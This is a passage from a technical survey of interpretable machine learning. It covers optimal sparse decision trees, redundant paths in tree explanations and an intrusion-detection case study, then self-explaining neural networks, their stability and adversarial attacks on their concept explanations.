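A greedy algorithm can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is true (the exclusive-or function), and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing either feature alone leaves the label at fifty-fifty, so neither question lowers the impurity. Yet a tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ on both branches always predicts the label correctly.

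If we now add a feature $x_3$ that agrees with the label 60% of the time, splitting on it lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.48, so the greedy algorithm puts it at the root. Within each branch, $x_1$ and $x_2$ again look useless. If the tree can test only two features per case, the greedy tree stays at 60% accuracy, while the best tree reaches 100%.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*. For any depth limit, there are datasets on which greedy growth does hardly better than chance, although a tree within that limit is almost perfect. Gaps this large are rare on real data. Earlier comparisons that they cite found an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and gaps as large as ten points on some datasets.

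A bad first question also harms the explanation. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point out in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that a greedy algorithm may use many later splits to undo a mistake near the top. Each of those splits lengthens the path, and so the explanation, for the cases that pass through it.

### Searching for the best small tree

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer's algorithm, OSDT, defines the best tree $T$ as the one that minimises

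$$R(T) = \text{error}(T) + \lambda \times \text{leaves}(T),$$

where the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong. The setting $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. They applied it to ProPublica's data on 7,215 people assessed with COMPAS, predicting who would be arrested within two years of release. With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 36 mistakes. The optimal tree at that price was 66.9% accurate.

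Finding such a tree is difficult because there are so many candidates. Hu and colleagues counted the possible trees for yes-or-no features:

| Maximum depth | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 5.3 million | 941 million |
| 4 | $9.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{28}$ |

The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the data. An exact algorithm therefore has to rule out most trees without evaluating them individually.

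OSDT does this by branch and bound. It builds trees piece by piece and keeps a record of the best complete tree so far. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.01 and that the best tree has five leaves and an error of 15%, so its objective is 0.20. Suppose also that the algorithm reaches a partial tree with four leaves, two of which will not be split further and already misclassify 17% of all cases. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, the objective would be at least $0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21$, so the algorithm can discard this partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

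Other bounds narrow the search further. Growing a tree adds at least one leaf, so the algorithm can add another $\lambda$ to the bound before deciding whether to continue. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, any tree must get one of them wrong, so some errors are certain in advance. In tests with individual bounds switched off, these two were the most valuable, shortening the time to reach the optimum by a factor of at least a hundred.

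The experiments also showed that greedy trees are often optimal or close to it. OSDT starts from CART's solution, so it cannot do worse than CART on the objective, even when stopped early. Its improvement was clearer over BinOCT, an earlier optimiser that considers only complete trees of a fixed depth. On Monk1, an artificial benchmark, BinOCT's tree had two useless splits and was 91% accurate on the training data, while OSDT's was 100% accurate.

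GOSDT, the successor that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, avoids solving the same subproblem twice. For example, asking about the cap and then the breast selects the same goldfinches as asking in the opposite order. GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the cases it contains, so it finds the best subtree for those goldfinches only once.

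Continuous measurements still require a lot of computation, because every threshold between two neighbouring values becomes a separate yes-or-no feature. Some optimisers drop thresholds between neighbouring cases of the same class, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

The SPLIT algorithm (Babbar et al.) instead skips part of the search. It relies on the observation that near-optimal trees tend to have greedy splits near their leaves, where few cases and few further questions remain. For a tree of depth five, SPLIT searches the first two levels thoroughly and scores each candidate by completing it greedily. It then replaces the greedy lower parts of the chosen tree with optimal subtrees. SPLIT took about 10 seconds on a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., compared with about 1,000 for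 GOSDT. A variant called LicketySPLIT, which looks only one level ahead at each step, usually took about one second.

Babbar and colleagues found a negligible loss in accuracy with SPLIT. The gain in speed disappears when $\lambda$ is so high that only tiny trees are worth considering, but then all the methods finish in about a second. Unlike GOSDT, SPLIT doesn't prove that no better tree exists, though this probably matters little to someone who wants a good tree to read.

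### A path may contain more than the reason

A tree that computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$" can test $x_1$ first and then, if $x_1$ is false, test $x_2$. The tree's explanation for the input $(0, 1)$ is then "$x_1$ is false and $x_2$ is true". The first condition is unnecessary, since $x_2 = 1$ guarantees the result whatever $x_1$ is.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the number of unnecessary tests on a path can be arbitrarily large. Take the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or … or $x_m$". If the first feature tested is true, the function is true. If it is false, the same problem remains with one feature fewer. A case where only the last feature tested is true therefore goes through all $m$ tests, although that feature alone is enough to determine the prediction. This happens whatever the order of the tests, so optimising the tree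 does not help. OSDT and GOSDT penalise the number of leaves, not the tests that a particular case didn't need.

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets to measure how common this is. With a commercial tool intended for interpretable trees and a maximum depth of six, an average of 32.1% of paths had at least one unnecessary feature. With an older tool, ITI, the average was 46.9%. The share ranged from zero for a dataset of pen-written digits to 86% for one of car evaluations. In published optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of paths had unnecessary features, including three of the five paths in a tree for the COMPAS data. One path in such a tree tested five features when two would have been enough.

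A simple algorithm can remove the surplus features from a path. It drops features one at a time, letting the dropped feature take any value, and checks whether the case could then reach a leaf with a different prediction. If so, it puts the feature back, and if not, it leaves the feature out. For the input $(0, 1)$, it can drop $x_1$ because every case with $x_2 = 1$ gets the same prediction. It has to keep $x_2$ because dropping it could lead to the opposite prediction. Processing a whole tree from the commercial tool took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds for training it.

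If a path has two overlapping sets of sufficient features, the order in which the algorithm tries the features decides which set it returns. In one large tree, a path of ten features had 39 different minimal explanations. Finding the shortest explanation is again NP-hard.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretable means that explanations are succinct. The full path still faithfully records which tests the tree applied. But it can include tests that were not needed for the prediction, so a doctor who reads it might give weight to a symptom that made no difference. The shortened version keeps tests that are together sufficient for the prediction, and it meets Sokol and Vogt's condition for truthfulness because it uses only the tree's own tests.

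People may also want to know which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. For the input $(0, 1)$, changing $x_2$ alone would have been enough. Izza and colleagues show that it is easy to list every minimal set of features whose change could alter a tree's prediction, because each set corresponds to a path with a different prediction.

### One changed case, a different tree

Greedy trees are sensitive to small changes in the training data. In the example with ten birds, the chosen question separated three goldfinches from the other seven birds. Suppose someone recorded one warbler's answer wrongly, so that it joined those three. One group would then contain three goldfinches and one warbler, and the other would contain two goldfinches and four warblers. The average impurity would rise from 0.29 to 0.42, so the algorithm would instead choose the other question, still at 0.32,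 as the root. That would change the first line of every explanation.

An exact search doesn't remove the problem, because the best tree's Rashomon set may contain many trees that are nearly as good. An extension of SPLIT collects trees whose objective is within 0.01 of the best. With $\lambda = 0.02$ and a maximum depth of five, it found 27 such trees for the COMPAS data and 528 for a dataset of home-equity loans. A small change in the data could make any one of them the best, and an applicant's path could then use different features.

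One remedy is to measure how important a feature is across all the good trees, and to repeat this on resampled versions of the data. For ten resampled versions of the bicycle data, the extension took 194 seconds, compared with 14,330 for an exact method, and produced almost identical importance scores. Such a score can show that a feature in a path is replaceable, but because it describes the whole collection of trees, it does not explain why a particular tree made its prediction.

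A finished tree gives the same path to every case that reaches the same leaf, so small differences between cases usually don't change the explanation. They can change it a great deal when the cases fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the tree tests whether a bill is longer than 11 millimetres, birds with bills of 10.9 and 11.1 millimetres take different branches, and the rest of their paths may have little in common.

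### When a tree is too large to read

There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. Babbar and colleagues use the number of leaves as their main measure, citing studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of those studies also found that people preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. This may be because many cases reach a leaf after only one or two questions in a deep tree with few leaves.

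The trees that Izza and colleagues trained with ITI on harder datasets far exceed any plausible size limit for a readable tree. The largest has 9,969 nodes (questions and leaves together), a depth of 60 and an accuracy of 76%. Even a single path through it is hard to follow when the path has 42 features. Removing the unnecessary features leaves between 10 and 14. In a tree for thyroid disease, this reduced one path from 40 features to five or six.

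Even so, a user can't check all of such a model in advance, although a court or a bank could do that with a five-leaf tree.

### An applied example: detecting network intrusions

Prasse and colleagues cite *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) as their example of a decision tree among ante-hoc methods. In that paper, Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues trained a tree to tell attacks on a computer network from normal traffic. They used the 1999 KDD Cup dataset, which contains simulated attacks on a network modelled on a small US Air Force base. Each connection has 41 features, such as the network service and the number of bytes sent. They trained the tree on 60 percent of the data and used entropy to choose its questions.

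The tree's root tests whether the same host has received at least 80 connections in the past two seconds. A security engineer would probably find this test sensible, because a flood of connections is a typical sign of a denial-of-service attack, the most common type of attack in the data. Two rules cover nearly all the cases. One uses the connection count and one other feature to label 49% of the cases malicious, with a stated probability of 97%. The other labels 47% of the cases normal after four tests.

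The second test in the malicious rule is harder to understand. It requires a feature called V6 to be below 2. The paper identifies V6 as the connection's error status. Error status is a category, so the reader can't tell what "below 2" means and therefore can't fully understand the rule.

The tree was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two methods that draw a straight boundary between the classes. Mahbooba and colleagues call the improvement very marginal, and they did not compare the tree with an ensemble of trees. They also ranked the features by importance, and the network service came second. Its rank may be partly an artefact, because service is a category with many possible values and, as they acknowledge, entropy-based trees favour such features.

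The claim that the tree increases trust rests on the argument that if-then rules resemble the way people think, so network staff can understand them and act on them. Nobody tested this on network staff. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh showed their explanations to nine domain experts. Their model was an opaque ensemble of trees with over 99% accuracy, and they explained it with LIME, a post-hoc method that approximates a model's behaviour near a single case. The study of the tree, an ante-hoc model, therefore has weaker evidence about how its explanations affect people than the LIME study does.

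A decision tree can also produce long rules. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, the tree that ITI learned from the KDD Cup data was 99% accurate but had 269 nodes. Three of its paths contained 23 to 27 features, of which 11 to 13 were enough to determine the prediction.

### What a small tree gives up in accuracy

A small tree works poorly when many features each contribute a little. Suppose the label is decided by a majority vote of nine yes-or-no features. A tree can stop only once five features agree, so it needs 252 leaves to be always right, whatever order it tests the features in. A linear model can represent the same rule with nine equal weights and a threshold. A boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, can represent it with nine trees that each test one feature.

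Boosting gains accuracy in this way, but a prediction no longer comes from a single path. Each case passes through every tree in the ensemble, so an explanation would have to combine all of those paths.

How much accuracy a small tree loses compared with a larger model depends on the data. Among the trees of depth six or less that Izza and colleagues trained, one with 20 leaves classified mushrooms with 100% accuracy on test data, so a larger model could not do better. Another, with 64 leaves, classified the 26 letters of the alphabet with only 58% accuracy. In the COMPAS data, people with the same recorded features have different outcomes, which limits the accuracy of an ensemble as much as that of a tree.

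*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a boosted ensemble to shorten GOSDT's search for a single tree. GOSDT uses the ensemble to estimate which thresholds are worth trying and how accurate a subtree could be. On the COMPAS data and a set of credit applications, the ensemble consisted of 40 trees with one question each, and GOSDT found single trees that matched the ensemble's performance. This supports Rudin's view that simple models can be good enough for such tables. It is a modest test, however, because an ensemble of one-question trees cannot represent interactions between features, such as exclusive-or.

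These results don't give a general estimate of the gap. The experiments with OSDT and SPLIT mostly compare trees with other trees, and the intrusion study compares a tree with linear models. A fair test would compare a tree small enough to read with a fully tuned boosted ensemble and a current neural network for tables, all on the same data, and report the tree's number of leaves alongside the accuracy.

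### Why raw pixels defeat the method

Each question in a tree tests a single feature, and a single pixel reveals almost nothing about a bird. If the goldfinch moves a little to the left, the pixel that showed its cap now shows the sky. The bird is recognisable from how pixels relate to one another. The simplest relation is an edge, where two neighbouring pixels differ. For black and white pixels, testing whether two differ is the exclusive-or function, which greedy growth fails to learn.

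An exact search is also infeasible. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With 256 brightness levels, each number allows 255 thresholds, which makes about 38 million yes-or-no features. OSDT was designed for tens of features. Even LicketySPLIT's running time grows with the square of the number of features.

Even if someone found an accurate tree, a birdwatcher couldn't use its paths, because each one would be a list of tests such as "pixel 80,412 is brighter than 131, and pixel 9,077 is darker than 46".

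A neural network avoids the first two problems by learning useful features from the pixels. But a tree is hard to train together with the network, as Ji and colleagues note, because it doesn't fit the gradient-based methods that networks use to learn. A yes-or-no test gives the same answer when its input changes very slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the network in improving the features it passes to the tree. Designers who want a tree for images have to supply it with ready-made concepts or soften its tests so that they have a usable gradient.

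## How does a self-explaining neural network work, and are its explanations stable?

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) has the form of a linear model but computes new coefficients for every input. It can learn from raw pixels by gradient-based training, which a decision tree can't do. It usually learns its own concepts, so it doesn't need the concept labels that a concept bottleneck model requires. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola developed the design in stages, starting from linear regression.

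### From fixed coefficients to coefficients for each input

A linear regression without a constant term predicts $f(x) = \theta_1x_1 + \dots + \theta_nx_n$. The first generalisation lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$, where a neural network computes $\theta(x)$. A yellow patch could then count strongly towards "goldfinch" in one photograph and hardly at all in another. The result is a dynamic linear model, like a B-cos network.

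The second step replaces the pixels with concepts. A function $h$ turns the image into $k$ concept scores, and the model computes $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. Suppose an image has concept scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the network gives these concepts the coefficients 2 and −1. The contributions are 1.8 and −0.2, so the output is 1.6. The explanation is the two scores and their coefficients. A classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each class, and a user normally looks at those for the predicted class.

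The last step allows other ways of combining the contributions than adding them up:

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big).$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call such a model self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

- **P1.** The function $g$ is monotone and completely additively separable, so the contributions do not interact.
- **P2.** Raising a contribution never lowers the output: $\partial g/\partial z_i \ge 0$ for each $z_i = \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$.
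- **P3.** The coefficients are "locally difference bounded" by the concepts. Around every input $x_0$ there is a neighbourhood and a constant $L$ such that $\lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$.
- **P4.** Each $h_i(x)$ is an interpretable representation of the input.
- **P5.** The number of concepts $k$ is small.

Adding the terms together meets P1 and P2, and the experiments used only plain sums. P4 and P5 depend on the application, so the designer has to judge them. Training has to bring about the remaining condition, P3.

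### Why the form alone explains nothing

Take $h(x) = x$ and any function $f$ at all, however opaque. For every input other than zero, define

$$\theta(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

For any model $f$ and nonzero input $x$, let $\theta(x) = f(x)\,x/\lVert x\rVert^2$. Then $\theta(x)^\top x = f(x)\,\lVert x\rVert^2/\lVert x\rVert^2 = f(x)$, so any model can be written as a linear model with input-dependent coefficients. Its explanations are even complete, meaning that the feature contributions $\theta(x)_i x_i$ sum to the output.

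These explanations are still worthless. Input $i$ contributes $f(x)\,x_i^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$, so the largest input values always get the largest shares. If one network recognised goldfinches by their caps and another by the garden feeder, both would give each pixel the same share. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), an analysis of networks that explain predictions about graphs, sets a minimal requirement that applies here too. Explanations of two different classifiers should differ for at least one input to which both give the same label. The coefficients above differ between classifiers only by an overall factor.

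These coefficients can be misleading. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the input $(0.9, 0.2)$, the output is 1.6 and the true coefficients are 2 and −1, but the formula gives about 1.69 and 0.38. These also produce 1.6, but they make $x_2$ appear to increase the output, although raising it lowers the output.

When the concepts are learned, $h$ can also end up with a single concept whose score is always 1. Then $f(x) = \theta(x)$, and the whole prediction comes from the network that computes the coefficients.

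Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that without further constraints their model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and "surely no more interpretable". *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, makes the same point, and Ji and colleagues extend it to all networks that compute explicit contributions. Without constraints, these contributions may encode spurious correlations or depend on complicated interactions between features.

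### What the stability condition adds

P3 rules out the constant concept, because if $h$ never changes, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and $\theta$ cannot change either. But it does not rule out the first construction. For a smooth $f$, the coefficients $f(x)x/\lVert x\rVert^2$ also vary smoothly away from $x = 0$, and P3 allows any finite $L$. The stricter requirement that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use in training excludes these coefficients, because it says that coefficients should also describe how the output responds to small changes.

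To derive it, suppose for a moment that the coefficients were constant. The output would then depend on the image only through the concepts, and the chain rule would give

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \theta^\top J_x^h(x).$$

The Jacobian $J_x^h$ is a table of how quickly each concept score changes with each pixel. In a SENN the coefficients do vary, so the two sides differ. Training penalises the difference:

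$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x)\big\rVert.$$

When $g$ is a sum, the product rule splits the gradient of $\sum_i\theta_ih_i$ into $\sum_i \theta_i\nabla h_i$, which comes from changes in the concepts, and $\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$, which comes from changes in the coefficients. The penalty is the size of the second part. In the linear example, the coefficients $(2, -1)$ equal the gradient, so their penalty is zero. The misleading coefficients have a penalty of about 1.4.

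A low penalty does not guarantee a stable explanation. If two concepts always have equal scores, the network can shift weight from one to the other between neighbouring images. The two changes cancel in the sum, so the penalty stays the same even though the explanation has changed. A second example is an ordinary ReLU network without added constants, which is exactly linear within each of many regions. Its own gradient can therefore serve as $\theta(x)$, with zero penalty at almost every input, but the coefficients can still jump at the border between two regions. P3 forbids such jumps, but a penalty computed at individual training images can miss them.

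In the reports published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer of the paper raised a related objection. The reviewer argued that computing $\theta(x)$ with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability", and that the stability condition makes the model readable only in a very small region around the current input. To understand why this input led to this prediction, a user would need comparisons with quite different inputs. This criticism holds for the coefficients, because the explanation for one bird gives a concept's weight for that bird only, and the user can't infer from it the weight for the next one.

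### Learning concepts that have no names

The designer can supply $h$, for instance as measurements that doctors already use. Otherwise the network has to learn it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that learned concepts should preserve the relevant information about the input (fidelity), that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe an input (diversity), and that people should immediately understand what each concept means (grounding).

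For fidelity, they train $h$ as an autoencoder. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image $\hat x$ from the concept scores alone, and a reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ grows with the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h.$$

The first term measures classification errors, and $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the weights of the stability and reconstruction terms, respectively. A sparsity penalty encourages diversity by favouring explanations with few active concepts.

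The loss contains no term for grounding, so after training the user sees the few images that score highest for each concept and has to work out what they have in common. In a digit classifier from the paper, the images that scored high for one concept were mostly sevens with a prominent diagonal stroke, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpreted the concept as "diagonal stroke". On CIFAR-10, the concepts corresponded to dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the model mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

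### The experiments of 2018

The main tests used MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), several tables from the UCI repository, and ProPublica's COMPAS data. For the tables, the inputs themselves served as concepts.

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the stability penalty to 98.7% at its highest setting. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%. These figures cannot be compared with the optimal tree's 66.9%, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had removed people whose label disagreed with a strong majority of otherwise identical cases. On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56%, which they considered normal for a network of that size. They described the results on the UCI tables only as competitive.

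The SENN paper tests faithfulness by removing one feature or concept at a time, measuring how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and correlating the drops with the coefficients. It reports that SENN did better than two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. The test is also cleaner for SENN, because setting a coefficient to zero removes exactly that concept's contribution, whereas blacking out pixels produces an unnatural image. But a good result is less informative, since an additive model almost has to pass a test that deletes its own terms. The test also does not measure whether a concept corresponds to anything in the image.

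For stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the point that maximises

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert}.$$

For post-hoc methods, the explanation replaces $\theta$ and the raw input replaces $h$. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than every method compared with it. If anything, the search put SENN at a disadvantage, because it could follow SENN's gradients but had only 40 attempts per input for LIME and 200 for the others. In one example, adding slight noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly altered the post-hoc explanations. In another, two people in the COMPAS data differed only in whether they were recorded as African American, and the penalty made their explanations more similar.

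A stronger penalty generally cost accuracy, although a mild one often improved it, probably because it also reduced overfitting.

### Same prediction, different concepts

When the network learns its concepts, the ratio $\hat L$ can miss unstable explanations. It counts changes in the coefficients as instability, but changes in the concept scores appear only in the denominator. If a tiny change to the image greatly changes all the concept scores but barely changes the coefficients, the ratio is close to zero, which indicates excellent stability, even though a user would see a completely different explanation.

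Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that such changes are easy to find. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using code from the original authors. For an image $x$ and a target image $x_t$ of a different digit, they looked for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x^*) - h(x_t)\rVert + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_y(f(x^*), y).$$

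The first term moves the concept scores towards those of the target, and the second keeps the prediction at the original digit $y$. No pixel value could change by more than 0.3. In the main example, an altered nine received almost the same concept scores as a two, but the model still classified it as a nine. The coefficients hardly changed, which surprised Zheng and colleagues because they had expected the network to compute coefficients suited to a two. They did not explain this result.

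They then attacked the whole test set, trying 100 random targets for each image. The altered images' concept scores were typically closer to those of a different digit than unaltered images' scores were to those of their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

Constant coefficients did not keep explanations stable in PrototypeDL, an earlier network that classifies an image by its distances to learned prototype digits. Its weights are fixed, so its $\hat L$ is exactly zero. An unaltered image of a two was 0.23 away from the nearest prototype of a two. After the attack, that distance was 1.29 and the closest prototype was a zero, at 0.94, but the network still predicted "two".

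These explanations were arguably still faithful, because the concept scores in the altered nine's explanation were the ones the network used. But they were not stable, so users could not reliably draw conclusions from the concepts. The attack shows that bad changes exist near most images, but not that ordinary camera noise would cause them. Zheng and colleagues suggest training $h$ on attacked images or adding a condition like P3 that limits how fast $h$ itself can change. Concept bottleneck models share SENN's weakness, because they also compute their concept scores with a deep network that has no such limit.

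In *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) attacked predictions instead of explanations, using 1,000 MNIST images. Small unstructured changes did little harm, but changes that resembled parts of digits greatly reduced accuracy. Pepe and colleagues had argued that manipulating a self-explaining model's explanation would also damage its prediction, making tampering harder to hide, but Zheng's altered nine is a counterexample.

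### What re-implementations found

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, four graduate students rebuilt SENN from scratch. They reproduced its accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but the stability penalty reduced accuracy much more than the original paper had reported. They also struggled to find an example whose explanation made sense, and considered such examples unrepresentative. This suggests that the published illustrations were better than what a user would usually get, but the project was small and the explanations were judged by eye, so it does not refute the original results.

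The students blame part of the problem on how SENN presents its concepts. It shows the images that score highest on each concept, but this choice is arbitrary, since the lowest-scoring images might suggest another meaning. A single concept may also mix properties such as thickness and roundness, which sparsity does not prevent. The students replaced the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a variant that encourages its hidden values to vary independently. Its decoder can draw how an image changes as one concept's value rises, for example a digit that gradually becomes wider, but the concepts still overlapped.

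*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, another re-implementation, points to a conflict within the loss. To rebuild an image, the concepts have to record details such as slant and line thickness, which don't help identify the digit. The proposed model uses a separate autoencoder for these details. Its accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was similar to SENN's, and small changes to its concept values produced more recognisable images, but diversity did not clearly improve.

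*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared learned concepts with human ones more systematically. It tested a SENN with five concepts on MNIST against "loop", "vertical line", "horizontal line" and "curvature". Three of the five corresponded well to a loop, a vertical line and a horizontal line, with a correlation of 0.71 for the vertical line. The other two matched none of the four. They may represent something else that a person could name, but a user who got an explanation based on them would not know what it was. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that people also struggle with concepts that text models learn without annotations.

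### Successors that scale to large images

The original loss takes a lot of computation for large photographs because it needs the Jacobian, which has one entry per concept and pixel value. For 20 concepts and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about three million entries per image. The original design is still used for smaller inputs, as in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025).

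In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) remove the Jacobian by making the coefficients constant. Each concept, which they call a feature, has a weight of $+\alpha$, $-\alpha$ or 0 for each class, so it counts for the class, against it or not at all. They train an ordinary network, select 50 of its features, and compute a sparse final layer. They keep the layer's largest weights (five per class on average) and set them all to the same size. They then freeze these weights, train the rest of the network further so that the features adapt to their classes, and repeat the cycle several times. Because 200 bird species share 50 features, a feature cannot easily specialise in one species.

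On CUB, Q-SENN was 85.9% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary network and 82.2% for a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. When the birds' backgrounds changed after training, as in the test by Koh and colleagues, Q-SENN was 67.3% accurate, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary network and 36.9% for the bottleneck model. The bottleneck model therefore did not show the advantage over the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues had found.

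*QPM* (2025) chooses the features and assigns exactly five to each class in a single optimisation. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also requires many similar classes to differ in only one feature. In one CHiQPM model, the shiny and the bronzed cowbird share all features but one, which responds to a red eye. If the eye is unclear in a photograph, the model can return a set of similar black birds instead of a single species. To include the correct species 90% of the time on CUB, its sets needed 1.73 species on average, compared with 1.32 for a standard method without explanations.

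The table shows accuracy in percent as measured in the CHiQPM paper, with the same type of underlying network throughout.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

CHiQPM loses 0.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet, while Mechanistic CBM loses 4.0 with about five concepts per prediction. The two models differ in more than whether their concepts have names, so the comparison is only rough. Still, CHiQPM's five unnamed features per class are evidently enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

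Norrenbrock and his co-authors count both models as SENNs, but both have constant coefficients, which makes them linear models on learned features. SENN differed from a linear concept bottleneck model because its coefficients varied. Constant coefficients do let the user read the weights for every class in advance. The attack by Zheng and colleagues remains a concern, since it also worked on PrototypeDL's constant weights.

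In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) worked on grounding instead. Their network, VisCoIN, also has a linear last layer, but it connects the concepts to a pretrained image generator. To see what a concept means for a particular bird, the user multiplies the concept's score by up to four and looks at how the generated picture changes. In one case, the bird's red eye grew larger.

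VisCoIN was 79.4% accurate on CUB, against 80.6% for the network it was built on. Removing its most relevant concepts and regenerating the image lowered the predicted class's probability by a median of 0.25, compared with 0.03 for random concepts. For FLINT, an earlier method, the drop was close to zero. Part of that difference may come from FLINT's poorer reconstructions, because the test depends on the regenerated image. A single concept can also mix several meanings. In photographs of faces, raising one concept made people squint and gave them more of a beard.

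More recent designs take concepts from existing networks. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) cuts images into patches and breaks down a trained network's responses to them into recurring, non-negative components, such as one for wheels. These components become the nodes of a graph, and a second neural network classifies the image from that graph. The graph represents relations between concepts, but the second network is harder to interpret than a weighted sum. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) approximates an image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings, so it needs no concept labels.

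### Compared with a linear concept bottleneck model

In the linear bottleneck model from the goldfinch example, "black cap" has a weight of 4 for goldfinch in every photograph. A birdwatcher can check that weight before the model classifies any photographs. A SENN might give "black cap" a coefficient of 4 in one photograph and −1 in another, so there is no single weight to check.

Varying coefficients let a SENN represent relations that a sum with fixed weights cannot, such as the exclusive-or of two concepts. With $\theta_1 = 1 - h_2$ and $\theta_2 = 1 - h_1$, the output is $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_1h_2$, which is correct in all four cases. But when both concepts are present, both coefficients are zero. A reader could then conclude that neither concept matters, although removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1. The stability penalty discourages this solution because the output's gradient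 with respect to the concepts is $(-1, -1)$ at that point, while the coefficients are $(0, 0)$. The penalty therefore limits both how misleading the coefficients can be and which relations the network can represent.

A SENN needs no concept labels, which saves a great deal of work, and it can find useful properties that no expert listed. However, someone has to interpret the concepts afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) says that supervised concepts bring more trust and control, while unsupervised ones leave the interpretation to the people affected. This fits measurements on CUB, where Norrenbrock and colleagues scored how well features align with human-labelled attributes. An ordinary network scored 1.0, Q-SENN scored 2.2, and the jointly trained bottleneck model, which had learned from those labels, scored 3.0. But the experiments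 on leakage showed that even a labelled concept's score can contain information about things other than that concept.

Corrections are also harder in a SENN. A birdwatcher who sees a black cap can raise the "black cap" score in a concept bottleneck model, but has no obvious way to correct "concept 4" in a SENN. Even if the concept had a name, the result would be less reliable. In the first example, raising the second score from 0.2 to 1 lowers the output from 1.6 to 0.8 if the coefficients stay the same. But the network computed those coefficients from the original image, and might have computed different ones for an image that really contained the concept. A linear bottleneck model uses the same weights for both images.

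*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) adds unlabelled, SENN-style concepts to the labelled ones in a concept bottleneck model. Users can correct the labelled concepts. The unlabelled concepts supply information that the labelled ones lack, but someone still has to interpret them.

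## How does a B-cos network turn its computation into an explanation?

For a given image, each ordinary layer of a B-cos network is a linear function of its input, so multiplying the layers' weights together gives the network's coefficients. A self-explaining neural network instead has a separate part that computes its coefficients.

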